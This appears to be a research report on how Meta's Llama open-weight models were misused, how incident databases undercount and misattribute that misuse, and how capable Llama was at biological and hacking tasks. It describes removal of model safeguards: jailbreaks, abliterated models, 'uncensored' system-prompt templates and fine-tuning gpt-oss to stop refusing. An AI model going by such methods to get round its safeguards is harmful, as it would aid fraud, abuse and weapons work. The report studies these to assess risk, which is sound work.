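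Other people's summaries leave out these distinctions. *Incident 1020* is the entry for this finding in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. It lists LLaMA among the systems and Meta among the developers, but does not mention that one of the three models came from Alibaba. It also refers to hundreds of role-play scenarios, although UpGuard counted 108. Llama was probably involved, but the use of llama.cpp does not show that it was.

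### Muah.AI

The role-play service Muah.AI relabelled two Dolphin models, one derived from Mistral and one from Llama 3. Lin and colleagues learned this from users' conversations on its Discord server, which had more than 14,000 active users. Paid memberships cost $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and the more expensive ones added stronger models, including GPT-4.

In September 2024 a hacker stole the service's data. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reported that many users had been trying to create child abuse material. Hunt, the security researcher behind the data-breach alert site Have I Been Pwned, described an enormous volume of such requests in *Weekly update 421*.

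Together, these facts are only weak evidence that Llama wrote child abuse material for Muah.AI's customers, though it may have done so. Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024) describes the prompts, which were stolen along with 1.9 million email addresses, as instructions for generating images. Llama would not have handled image prompts, because a different kind of model generates pictures. But 404 Media described chatbot prompts, and the *Muah.AI* page from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, refers to details of chat histories. The stolen data may well have included both image prompts and chats.

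Even to attribute the text to Llama, somebody would have to show that the Llama derivative generated it rather than the Mistral one. The timing is also uncertain, because the menu that Lin and colleagues described included DeepSeek R1, which came out four months after the hack. At least some of their information is therefore later than the stolen data. The stolen prompts show what users asked for, but the model may have refused. Kotaku's *AI Companion Site Hacked, Data Reveals Users Trying To Simulate Child Abuse* rightly reported only that users were trying to do this and "possibly succeeding".

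Muah.AI prohibits scenarios involving child abuse, and Lin and colleagues report that it had begun to remove them. Some users responded by writing characters who were labelled as adults but otherwise portrayed as children.

### Whether text alone is illegal

Whether text alone legally counts as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depends on the country. US federal law defines child pornography as a "visual depiction", as Lee (2026) notes in *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal appeals court opinion. UpGuard called the role-play it found "CSAM", but text alone falls outside that federal definition.

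American obscenity law covers writing as well as pictures, so text about child abuse can be illegal. But the Supreme Court held in 1969 that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. In the *Anderegg* case, prosecutors allege that a man made realistic child abuse images with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The trial judge relied on the 1969 ruling to dismiss the possession charge, but not the production and distribution charges, and the government appealed. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argues that the appeals court's August 2026 decision shows why the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law.

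If it is doubtful that someone can lawfully be prosecuted for privately possessing realistic images, it must be at least as doubtful for text. The three academics Weiss and Sternlicht consulted in 2024 thought it would be hard to hold someone liable for acting out fantasies at home with no real person involved. A site that sells such text to the public probably faces more legal risk, because the 1969 ruling does not protect distribution.

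Australian law is stricter. In February 2026 a Sydney court ruled that an erotic novel was child abuse material, according to The Independent's *Australian court rules that ‘undeniably offensive’ erotic novel constitutes child sex abuse*. The main character was 18 but pretended to be a toddler. Ky Free Press reports that the book had reached 21 advance readers and that the judge gave its author an 18-month community corrections order. 1News' *Sydney ex-charity staffer spared jail over child abuse fiction* (2026) confirms that she avoided prison. No AI was involved, but the ruling suggests that Muah.AI users who made their characters nominally adult could still be prosecuted in Australia.

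The debate in Britain has mainly been about chatbot services. WIRED reported in 2025 that a child-protection charity wanted a new law against chatbots that simulate sexual communication with a child. That September, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse material online and works to have it removed, announced the first abuse images it had linked to AI chatbots. *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* (Hardy, 2025) describes a site where users could simulate sexual scenarios with child characters. When the IWF's analysts first looked, they found no images they could act on. According to the IWF's *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website*, they later reached a hidden section with criminal images and passed their findings to the police. The site became a criminal matter because of the images, and Llama does not make images.

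British law also has a gap. The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share what they produce, but not those that do neither. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to close the gap, and on 8 December 2026 they opened a consultation on how to use that power, according to the UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content or face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

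Such duties could apply to a business like Chub if it served British users. They would do little about a person running MythoMax on a laptop, because no provider is involved. Since the proposals concern illegal content, they would cover fictional text only where the text is illegal.

### Whether fictional text leads to abuse

None of the cases above has a known victim in the way a fraud case does. The concern is that text depicting child abuse makes some readers more likely to abuse a real child, and experts disagree about whether it does.

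Paul Bleakley, who studies online sexual abuse of minors at the University of New Haven, told Weiss and Sternlicht that these chatbots could lower "the bar of access". Jacob Appel, a psychiatrist at Mount Sinai in New York, thought they might protect real children by giving people an alternative to material made from actual abuse, though he said it was too soon for firm conclusions. Chub's founder, who had a financial interest in the argument, made it more confidently.

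These are opinions about what might happen, and good data would be hard to get. People who seek out such text may already be more likely than others to offend, so their rate of offending would not show whether the text had encouraged or restrained them. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography, partly because it found the connection to later crimes too indirect. The ruling concerned how much evidence the government needs before it can restrict speech, so it doesn't settle what effect the material has.

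Older research on written stories may not transfer well to chatbots. Lore compared his site to Archive of Our own, a large library of fan fiction, and the comparison is fair on subject matter. But unlike a fixed story, a chatbot responds to the user, adapts to what they like and continues for as long as they do. The longest scenario in UpGuard's data ran to 150 messages in a day. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, warned Weiss and Sternlicht that companies could tune sexual chatbots to be addictive. If this kind of text does change behaviour, chatbots seem more likely than stories to have that effect.

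Children who use role-play chatbots can also be harmed. After the large role-play service Character.AI stopped teenagers from talking to its chatbots, small developers sought out those teenagers on Reddit, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). This risk exists regardless of how fiction affects adults. But the report does not connect it to Llama, and such sites can also run on hosted models.

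### Why open weights matter more here than in fraud

The developers' own accounts suggest that refusals and bans, more than quality, drove them towards open models. Jan Zoltkowski, who founded the role-play site Janitor AI, told Weiss and Sternlicht that GPT-4 was the best model for companions if prompted correctly. Another developer described small companies that built on ChatGPT and repeatedly had to evade OpenAI's enforcement. They no longer had to do this once they could use Llama. Fraudsters faced fewer refusals and bans, and in 2023 many of them stayed with OpenAI's models.

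Providers of hosted models don't stop all of this use. Users jailbreak the models, and Muah.AI sold access to GPT-4 alongside its uncensored models. But the risk of a ban makes it hard to run a lasting business on hosted models. With open weights, each site's operator decides what to allow, and people who run a model at home decide for themselves. Some of the sites in Weiss and Sternlicht's investigation screened out scenarios involving minors, while Chub mostly left its users' text alone.

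Open weights probably add a lot to the supply of this text, and certainly more than they add to the supply of scam emails. Llama contributed most in 2023 and early 2024. People had made erotic versions of EleutherAI's GPT-Neo before Llama existed, but the developer of a chatbot called Allie told Weiss and Sternlicht that the jump from earlier open models to the first Llama was "huge". By March 2025, one of the three role-play servers UpGuard found was using a Qwen derivative, and the other two could have done the same.

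Even if Llama greatly increased the supply of this material, the effect on children could be small or serious. Of the publicly documented misuses, this is the one where Llama most clearly gave people something that companies with hosted models were trying to deny them. It is also the one where the resulting harm is hardest to measure.

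## How much misuse goes unseen or is wrongly attributed

The public record of Llama misuse contains few cases. Misuse may be rare, but Meta cannot see it happening, and outsiders have mostly learned of it because someone was careless. Some of the recorded cases are also wrong, usually because someone mistook a program for a model or treated possible misuse as misuse that had happened.

### Why a hosted provider can count abuse

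When someone uses ChatGPT to write scam messages, every request passes through OpenAI's computers under an account. OpenAI can flag suspicious requests automatically, have staff read them, review the account's history and look for other accounts that behave the same way. It can then publish how many cases it has found. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since its public threat reports began in February 2024.

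That figure excludes any abuse of ChatGPT that OpenAI missed or chose not to publish, but Meta can't produce even a partial count like this for Llama. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, compares published weights to ordinary software because people copy them, compress them, retrain them and build them into products that the developer never sees.

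Other people could report the misuse they find to Meta, but there is little sign that this works. The AI Incident Database began recording developers' official responses to incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the database has collected very few. When Reuters asked Meta how people might report concerns about misuse of open models, a spokesperson declined to answer and pointed to Meta's protection tools for developers and its guide to responsible use, according to the Reuters story in Carrier Management. The spokesperson didn't mention the email address that Meta's own policy gives for such reports.

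OpenAI also cannot see what users do once they turn to an open model. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) states that assessing the operation's impact would require information from others, including the operators of any open models involved. If the surveillance tool did run on Llama, the model's operator was presumably the tool's developer or a customer, and neither is likely to provide that information.

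### How the known cases came to light

Dougan mentioned Llama at a public meeting in Moscow, and his network published stray model output along with the news. The developer of the Chinese surveillance tool asked ChatGPT to fix the code. UpGuard was looking for badly configured servers when it found the sexual role-play. If the people responsible had been a little more careful, the public would probably know nothing about Llama's part in these cases.

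A few cases surfaced in other ways. ChatBIT's makers published a paper, Chub's founder talked to reporters, and a security researcher tried to identify the models behind Nytheon. These operators had already made themselves visible to attract readers or customers. The record therefore overrepresents people who are careless, boastful or selling something. A fraudster who runs Llama on a laptop, reads each message before sending it and tells nobody will probably go undocumented unless police search the laptop.

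### The scan of exposed servers

The closest thing to a census of self-hosted models is *Silent Brothers*, a scan that SentinelLABS published in January 2026 with Censys, a company that maps the internet. The scan looked for machines running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to everyone. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 machines in 130 countries that strangers could reach. Llama was the most common model family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma 2, whether the researchers counted machines, observations or days online.

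Llama's lead may be partly due to how Ollama labels models. The three family names match the ones Ollama uses for model architectures, and Ollama also labels Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model "llama" because its architecture is nearly the same. If the researchers relied on those labels, their Llama figure includes some models from Meta's competitors.

The researchers may have counted some computers several times in the total of 175,108, because home internet connections can change address. Only 64% of the machines appeared more than once, and about 23,000 produced 76% of the observations.

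An earlier scan, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), shows how much such totals can shrink when checked. On one day in September 2025, Censys found Ollama on 21,100 machines. About 10,600 were left after it removed those that looked like honeypots, decoys that security companies set up to attract attackers. Censys then sent each remaining machine two harmless questions, and only about 1,500 answered either one, though some of the others may have timed out.

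Counts of exposed llama.cpp servers differ even more. Trend Micro, a security company, found 80 in 2024, of which 57 appeared to have no authentication. In April 2025, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 4,234, about ten times as many as UpGuard had found a month earlier. That study used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and matched page titles and a port number, which may have picked up servers that required a password or had already gone offline.

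| Scan | Software | Exposed machines |
|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro, 2024 | llama.cpp | 80 |
| UpGuard, March 2025 | llama.cpp | About 400 at a time |
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, April 2025 | llama.cpp | 4,234 |
| Censys, September 2025 | Ollama | 21,100 in one day, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| SentinelLABS, 293 days | Ollama | 175,108 in total, about 23,000 of them persistent |

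SentinelLABS and Censys looked for misuse by reading system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any message from a user. At least 201 machines, or about one in 870, had a standard template that told the model to drop its safeguards. The true number is higher, because the researchers could see only some of the prompts. They would also have missed people running abliterated models, which don't need a template to prevent refusals.

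The researchers gave Reuters a broader estimate. They could read the system prompts for about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, or just under 2% of all the models they observed. The overall share would be 7.5% if the prompts they couldn't read were similar, but nobody knows whether they are.

These figures show how people had set up their models, which is evidence of opportunity and sometimes of intent, but they don't measure harm. The same "uncensored" template could serve a novelist, a security tester or a fraudster. The potential harms on the researchers' list range from gore and hate speech to fraud and child sexual abuse material. The published analysis describes no victims or completed crimes. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who directs SentinelOne's research, told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal". He may know this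 from particular prompts, but the published numbers don't show how common such use is.

The scan also cannot set an upper limit on misuse, because it covers only machines exposed to the internet. Ollama accepts only local connections by default, so the scan would miss a careful criminal who kept that setting.

An open server can also hide who is using a model. Anyone who finds one can use it to write, for example, ten thousand phishing emails. An investigator who managed to trace the emails back to the model might find only a hobbyist who knew nothing about them. SentinelLABS describes this as a risk but reports no cases of it, though Censys mentions anecdotal cases of people misusing open servers.

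### What the incident databases list

The AI Incident Database's *LLaMA* page listed four incidents in early August 2026:

| Incident | Subject | Misuse of Llama? |
|---|---|---|
| 939 | Peer Review, the Chinese surveillance tool | Yes, if anyone used the tool |
| 1020 | The role-play servers that UpGuard found | Yes, probably |
| 731 | Several companies' models inventing names of software packages | No, a model error that attackers could exploit |
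| 996 | Pirated books in the training data | No, a copyright dispute about Meta's own conduct |

Llama misuse is therefore a tiny part of the AI Incident Database, whose incident numbers had reached at least 1783 according to its *Large language model developers* page. But the database holds more Llama cases than its LLaMA page lists. Incident 578, about sexual chatbots in 2023, is instead on the *Individual developers or creators using Meta's LLaMA model* page. A separate *Llama 3* page lists two more incidents, one about pirated books and the other about chatbots giving voters wrong information, but neither is misuse.

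CopyCop is a more important omission. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 701* collects 36 news reports about Dougan, but names OpenAI as the developer and lists the system only as "Large language models". That was reasonable in May 2024, when his network may still have been using ChatGPT, but it means a search for Llama misses the main propaganda case. The LLaMA page also omits ChatBIT, Chub and Nytheon.

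When nobody has identified the model involved in an incident, editors of the AI Incident Database can label it as unknown. The label *Unknown large language model* includes a romance scam, and a separate label, *Unknown large language models*, includes an identity-fraud case with 41 reports. Llama may have played a part in some of these incidents, but the entries don't show whether it did.

Many incidents never enter the database. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* explains that the database relies on public media reports, so the real number is probably higher. The AI Incident Database acknowledges in its analysis of AI journalism that its counts are incomplete. Newspapers are unlikely to cover a $300 scam, and even less likely to find out which model wrote the messages.

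The OECD's monitor, which collects AI incidents automatically from the news, lists about 18,900, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The two totals can't be compared directly because the OECD also counts hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm.

### From true cases to recorded ones

A simple relation shows why these counts can mislead:

**recorded cases = true cases × chance of detection × chance of naming the model**

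"Detection" here means that someone notices the misuse and makes it public. The last term is the chance that they also identify the model correctly. Detection and correct identification are both more likely for hosted models, because the provider can find the misuse in its own logs and already knows which model it runs.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Hosted models | Self-hosted models |
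|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 2% |
| Detected cases | 200 | 60 |
| Chance of naming the model | 95% | 25% |
| Recorded cases | 190 | 15 |

In this example, self-hosted misuse is three times as common as hosted misuse, but a reader who counted recorded cases would think it was less than a tenth as common. Another 45 self-hosted cases are public, but nobody has named the model used, so they would get a label like "Unknown large language model".

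Estimating the true number of cases from the recorded number requires knowing how often people detect misuse and how often they then name the model. Fifteen recorded cases could come from 300 true ones if people detected 10% and named the model in half of those. Nobody has measured either rate for Llama, so the short public record is compatible with hundreds of cases or many thousands.

Some types of misuse are also more likely to be recorded than others, which distorts the mix of recorded cases. A research paper that names its model, like the one on ChatBIT, is very likely to enter the record. Spam on X is easy to detect, but investigators may not be able to name the model, as with the Dolphin accounts that supported Republican candidates. Sexual role-play on a home computer is nearly impossible to detect. The prominence of propaganda and military research in the record is therefore poor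 evidence that people misuse Llama mainly for those purposes.

### Mistakes that inflate the record

Some misuse is wrongly attributed to Llama. The simplest error is to mistake a program with "llama" in its name for a Llama model. For example, one of the role-play servers that UpGuard found was using llama.cpp to run a Qwen derivative.

In 2024, assuming that a llama.cpp server was running Llama would often have been correct. Trend Micro found that the exposed servers mainly had models derived from Llama 3, followed by Mistral models. By September 2025, it was much less reliable to assume that a local model was Llama. When Censys queried Ollama servers about their prompts, the largest group of similar answers, 9% of the total, identified the model as DeepSeek-R1.

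Asking the model isn't a reliable way to identify it either. One server's reply to Censys identified the model as ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, which nobody can download. The server was probably running OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss. DeepSeek made two of its smaller R1 versions by fine-tuning Llama, so some of the models identified in replies as DeepSeek-R1 may have been Llama derivatives, and an investigator who relied on those replies would have missed that.

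People also count demonstrations and possible misuse as harm. The Reuters story about the SentinelLABS scan said that hackers "could" direct exposed models to produce spam, phishing and disinformation. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, a machine-written summary of the news, says the models "are being exploited by hackers" for these purposes. The entry classes the scan as an incident "due to realized harms", although it also says that no single discrete incident took place. The OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view, but anyone who downloads the totals will count this one with the real crimes.

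Descriptions of Peer Review changed in a similar way. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had put the code into use, but the AI Incident Database's entry title describes the campaign as "Used for Real-Time Monitoring" of speech on social media. Developers downloaded one of the invented software packages, huggingface-cli, more than 15,000 times, but it was an empty package that a security researcher, Bar Lanyado, had uploaded to see whether people would install it. His test showed a real weakness and infected no one.

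Repetition can make one operation look like many. Dougan appears in five incidents on the AI Incident Database's *John Mark Dougan* page, with 87 reports between them. Some are distinct events, such as a fake story about Kamala Harris and a campaign before the German election, so filing them separately is reasonable. But counting them as five independent groups using AI for propaganda would be a mistake. Counting news reports would inflate the total even more, since *From Incidents to Insights* examined 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, or about five each.

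The OECD also has at least two entries on Dougan's network. *AI-Driven Pro-Russian Disinformation Targets US Elections* (2024) names no model. *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) says the network uses Llama 3, without the word "likely" that Recorded Future had attached to the two versions it named. The same operation is therefore an OpenAI case, a Llama case or a case with no named model, depending on the entry.

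Correcting these errors would make the list of cases more accurate, but it wouldn't bring the list closer to the true total. If the list in the invented example had five false cases as well as the 15 real ones, removing them would still leave only 15 of the 3,000 true cases. Over-attribution does most of its damage through individual stories, because a single alarming case can influence a debate about regulation even if Llama had little to do with it.

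### What undercounting does to claims about small harms and catastrophes

Undercounting weakens claims about the amount of ordinary misuse more than other claims. The public record doesn't show whether fraud with Llama is rare or common. Small losses can also add up without any of them reaching the news. In a hypothetical case, if 100,000 people each lost an extra $500 because scammers had a private model, the total would be $50 million.

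Unseen misuse has less effect on judgements about marginal risk, because these depend mainly on what else was available. If the developer of the surveillance tool could have used Qwen for the same job, that is true however many similar tools exist. But the total effect still depends on the number of cases, since a small increase in harm per case adds up to more across a million cases than across a hundred.

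The claim that nobody has used Llama to cause a catastrophe is much safer. In the relation above, the chance of detection is close to 100% for an attack that kills hundreds of people. The chance of naming the model may be a good deal lower, because the attackers could have wiped their computers or used several models, though investigators would put far more effort into such an attack than into a scam and would search for any device the attackers had used. A publicly known catastrophe could in principle have involved Llama without the public knowing, so it makes sense to look for unexplained attacks as well as those attributed to Llama.

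Failed attempts at misuse are much easier to miss than successful ones. If someone asked a private copy of Llama for help with a biological weapon, got a useless answer and gave up, the only record might be on their own computer.

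## How capable Llama models were at the most dangerous tasks

Failed attempts at serious misuse leave little trace, so tests are the best evidence of how much Llama could have helped an attacker. Meta ran two studies of Llama 3 in 2024, one on planning chemical and biological attacks and one on hacking. In both, people who had the model did not do significantly better than people who had only the internet. Meta did not study versions of the model retrained for these tasks.

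### Thresholds and uplift

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has decided in advance to act, for example by testing the model further, adding safeguards or withholding it from the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets out the industry's reasoning that thresholds let developers and regulators deal with a hazard before it appears. A fixed threshold should also make it harder for a company to justify dropping a safeguard when a launch is due.

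Developers largely agree on where to put the threshold for biology. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a model crosses it if it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled people need to create a biological threat. OpenAI's version is called "High" and Anthropic's is called CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* treats the two as roughly the same. For hacking, OpenAI worries more about skilled attackers, who could use a model to automate the slow parts of their work.

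The easiest way to check a model against a threshold is to ask it specialist questions and compare its score with that of human experts. This measures what the model knows, but not how much it would help a novice, who may not know what to ask or may be unable to act on the answers.

An uplift study comes closer to the real question, because it measures what people can do:

**uplift = performance with the internet and the model − performance with the internet alone**

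Subtracting the internet-only result matters because a model that repeats a textbook adds nothing for someone who can find the textbook. But people vary a lot, which makes small differences hard to interpret. If 10 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 7 of 20 succeed without it, the model may have helped considerably, or the first group may have been more skilled. With groups that small, the result would be "no significant uplift" in either case.

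### Planning an attack on paper

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta study in which teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams used only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and search hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

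Specialists in biology, chemistry and operations then scored the plans on accuracy, detail, chance of success and similar qualities. They followed a structured procedure to reduce bias and settle disagreements, and Meta combined their scores into one number per plan. The teams with Llama did not score significantly higher. Meta got the same result when it analyzed the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models separately, and when it did the same for chemical and biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger from such weapons.

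Meta tested the model under favorable conditions, with tools and papers that many real users would not have set up. But the paper omits the number of teams, their average scores and the smallest difference the study could have detected. Meta says a preliminary study confirmed that the sample would be large enough, but without those figures a reader can't tell how large an effect the result rules out. The paper also doesn't specify whether the teams' copies of Llama still refused dangerous questions. If they did, the study partly measured refusals that a determined attacker would have removed.

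A written plan also leaves much of the work of making a weapon undone. A model could improve the plan without helping anyone do the laboratory work, or it could help most in the laboratory, where a novice needs to know why an experiment has failed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a later trial that tested laboratory work directly, compared novices who had only the internet with novices who could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests, and participants could not study the tasks at home. The trial found no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed the whole set of tasks. These models were about a year newer than Llama 3 and much stronger, so the result makes Meta's finding more believable.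 The result is weaker evidence about people with scientific training, who may be better at using a model's advice.

### Breaking into a computer

Meta published more detail about its hacking study in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The 62 volunteers were Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half technical staff without that background. Each spent an hour on a practice target from Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, with the internet but no language model. They then spent an hour on a different target of similar difficulty with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model. Meta counted how many phases of the attack each person completed and how long each phase took.

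| Group | Phases completed with Llama | Average time per phase with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | 9 minutes 12 seconds less |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 minute 44 seconds less |

No difference in phases completed was statistically significant, and no novice finished either target. One expert said the AI was "as bad as I am" at these exercises.

The novices' 22% gain is large enough to matter if it is real, but the study was poorly suited to showing whether it is. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that it could detect only large effects. Everybody did the exercise without Llama first, so the novices may have improved in the second hour because they had practised. Other problems could have hidden a benefit from Llama. Some people were late for meetings by the second hour, and some let the model finish long answers so that the observers could see them. Giving half the volunteers Llama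 in the first hour instead would have separated the effects of the model and practice.

Meta's other cyber tests had no human attackers. In one, Llama controlled a computer and tried to carry out the stages of a ransomware attack on another machine with known weaknesses. The 70-billion-parameter model made 20 attempts and the 405-billion-parameter model 23. Both were good at finding which network services were running, but neither managed to exploit a weakness.

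The 405-billion-parameter model did better on very small programs with deliberate flaws, beating GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's hosted model from a few months earlier, by more than 20%. In simulated phishing conversations, it was slightly less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo, which four people rated 2.90 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.62 for the Llama model and 1.53 for Mistral's Mixtral. Another language model played the victim, so the ratings may not apply to real victims.

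The largest Llama was about as capable at hacking as the hosted models of early 2024. It could help with simple steps but couldn't run an attack. This fits the documented criminal use of language models at the time, which was mostly to write messages and short pieces of code.

### What Meta did not test

Meta's phishing test used a version of Llama 3 that did not refuse, so the company's researchers knew refusals could hide what a model can do. But they did not report training any version to be better at biology or hacking. Wan and colleagues say people who fine-tuned the model, or gave it better tools and instructions, might have more success with autonomous attacks.

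OpenAI researchers later criticised this gap. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites the Llama 3 paper as an example of developers estimating harm from how often the released model refuses unsafe requests. This is a little unfair to Meta, which also ran the two uplift studies, but the paper's main point is right because attackers can change the model after its release.

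DeepSeek showed how much other people could add to Llama. In January 2025 it released a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama that it had trained on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, which Meta's original did not do. DeepSeek had no hostile purpose. Meta's 2024 tests did not cover DeepSeek's version. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) lists that version in its release table alongside Meta's own models, including Llama 4 Maverick, the last large Llama.

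Less public evidence exists on Llama 4 than on Llama 3. Meta's April 2025 model card describes tests for weapons and cyber risks and concludes that the models do not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. It gives no scores and describes no uplift study with participant numbers.

By then Meta had a policy for deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release. In version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta sets thresholds for moderate, high and critical risk by working backwards from scenarios that could end in catastrophe. A model is critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario, and Meta would stop developing it if it could not reduce the risk. A model is high risk if it would significantly help someone carry out a scenario but not enough to make it possible. Meta would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate.

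The line between high and critical risk is hard to draw, because help that turns a probable failure into a probable success could count as either. The word "uniquely" also made the critical threshold hard to reach. If a competitor had already published an equally dangerous model, Meta's would not be the only one that made the attack possible. In its later Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta asks instead whether a model would "substantially contribute" to the attack, so a model can now be critical even if others are equally dangerous.

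### Virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its collaborators, is the best-known exam in this area. It asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses, especially why an experiment might have gone wrong, and leaves out openly hazardous material. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, expert virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. Hosted models had begun to beat them before Meta released Llama 3:

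| Hosted model | Released | Share of experts it outscored | Largest Llama available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 67% | Llama 2 70B |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 53% | Llama 3 70B |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 75% | Llama 3.1 405B |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94% | Llama 4 Maverick |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100% | Llama 4 Maverick |

The percentages for Gemini and GPT-4o come from AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, and the GPT-5.5 percentage comes from SecureBio's pre-release tests of that model.

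GPT-4o is the most useful comparison for Llama. In Meta's evaluations, people preferred Llama 3.1 405B's answers on some kinds of task and GPT-4o's on others. If the two models also knew about the same amount of virology, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama of 2024, was close to the median expert on the written questions. This is a rough guess, because people can prefer a model's answers even if it doesn't know more biology. Llama 3.1 also couldn't read images, which 172 of the 279 questions require in the version of the test that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes.

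That estimate is consistent with Meta's uplift study. A model can match a virologist on an exam and still be of little use to a novice, who has to recognise a problem, describe it accurately and act on the reply. But the exam results make it harder to attribute Meta's finding to a lack of useful knowledge in Llama.

By 2025 Llama was probably not the most capable open model in biology. eWeek reports that DeepSeek-R1, which came out that January, scored 38.6% on the virology test, compared with 43.8% for o3. R1 can't read images, so its score may cover only the written questions. Three months before Llama 4 came out, an attacker who wanted help with biology without a provider watching already had a stronger option than Llama 3.

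### When other developers reached a threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for requiring them, though it had not shown that the model had. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons* notes that OpenAI also strengthened its safety measures that year. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use other tools, as having High capability in biology.

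These decisions depended on more than exam scores. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High three months earlier, although o3 had outscored 94% of the virologists. Some observers thought o3 and other models of that spring had already crossed the threshold. They disagreed with OpenAI mostly about how well exam scores predict real help to a novice, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 partly supports OpenAI's view.

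The comparable moment for hacking came in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its ability to break into software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had been measuring their hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps the institute has seen.

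On all three dates, Llama 4 Maverick was the best Llama model Meta had released. It was only a month old when Anthropic added its safeguards, but it was not a reasoning model and was probably much worse than Opus 4 at difficult scientific work. By the time of Mythos Preview, it was a year old and several Chinese open models had overtaken it.

Almost all of Llama's public history therefore comes before leading developers thought a model might give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Meta released its last Llama model a month before any of them first made that judgment. Llama models never came near the level of capability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

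### The test that OpenAI ran on its own open model

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and over a million dollars for computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build one of similar quality from scratch.

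The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on general tests. They then made separate versions for biology and hacking. They trained the biology version to search the web and gave it specialist questions, expert data, and laboratory instructions with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. The hacking version practised on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

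The retrained biology model improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and one point above it on the fourth. It answered written questions well but could not match human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 percentage points higher than the version of DeepSeek-R1 released that May.

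The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained models did not reach High in biology or hacking. OpenAI also asked three outside reviewers, including SecureBio, to criticise the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent.

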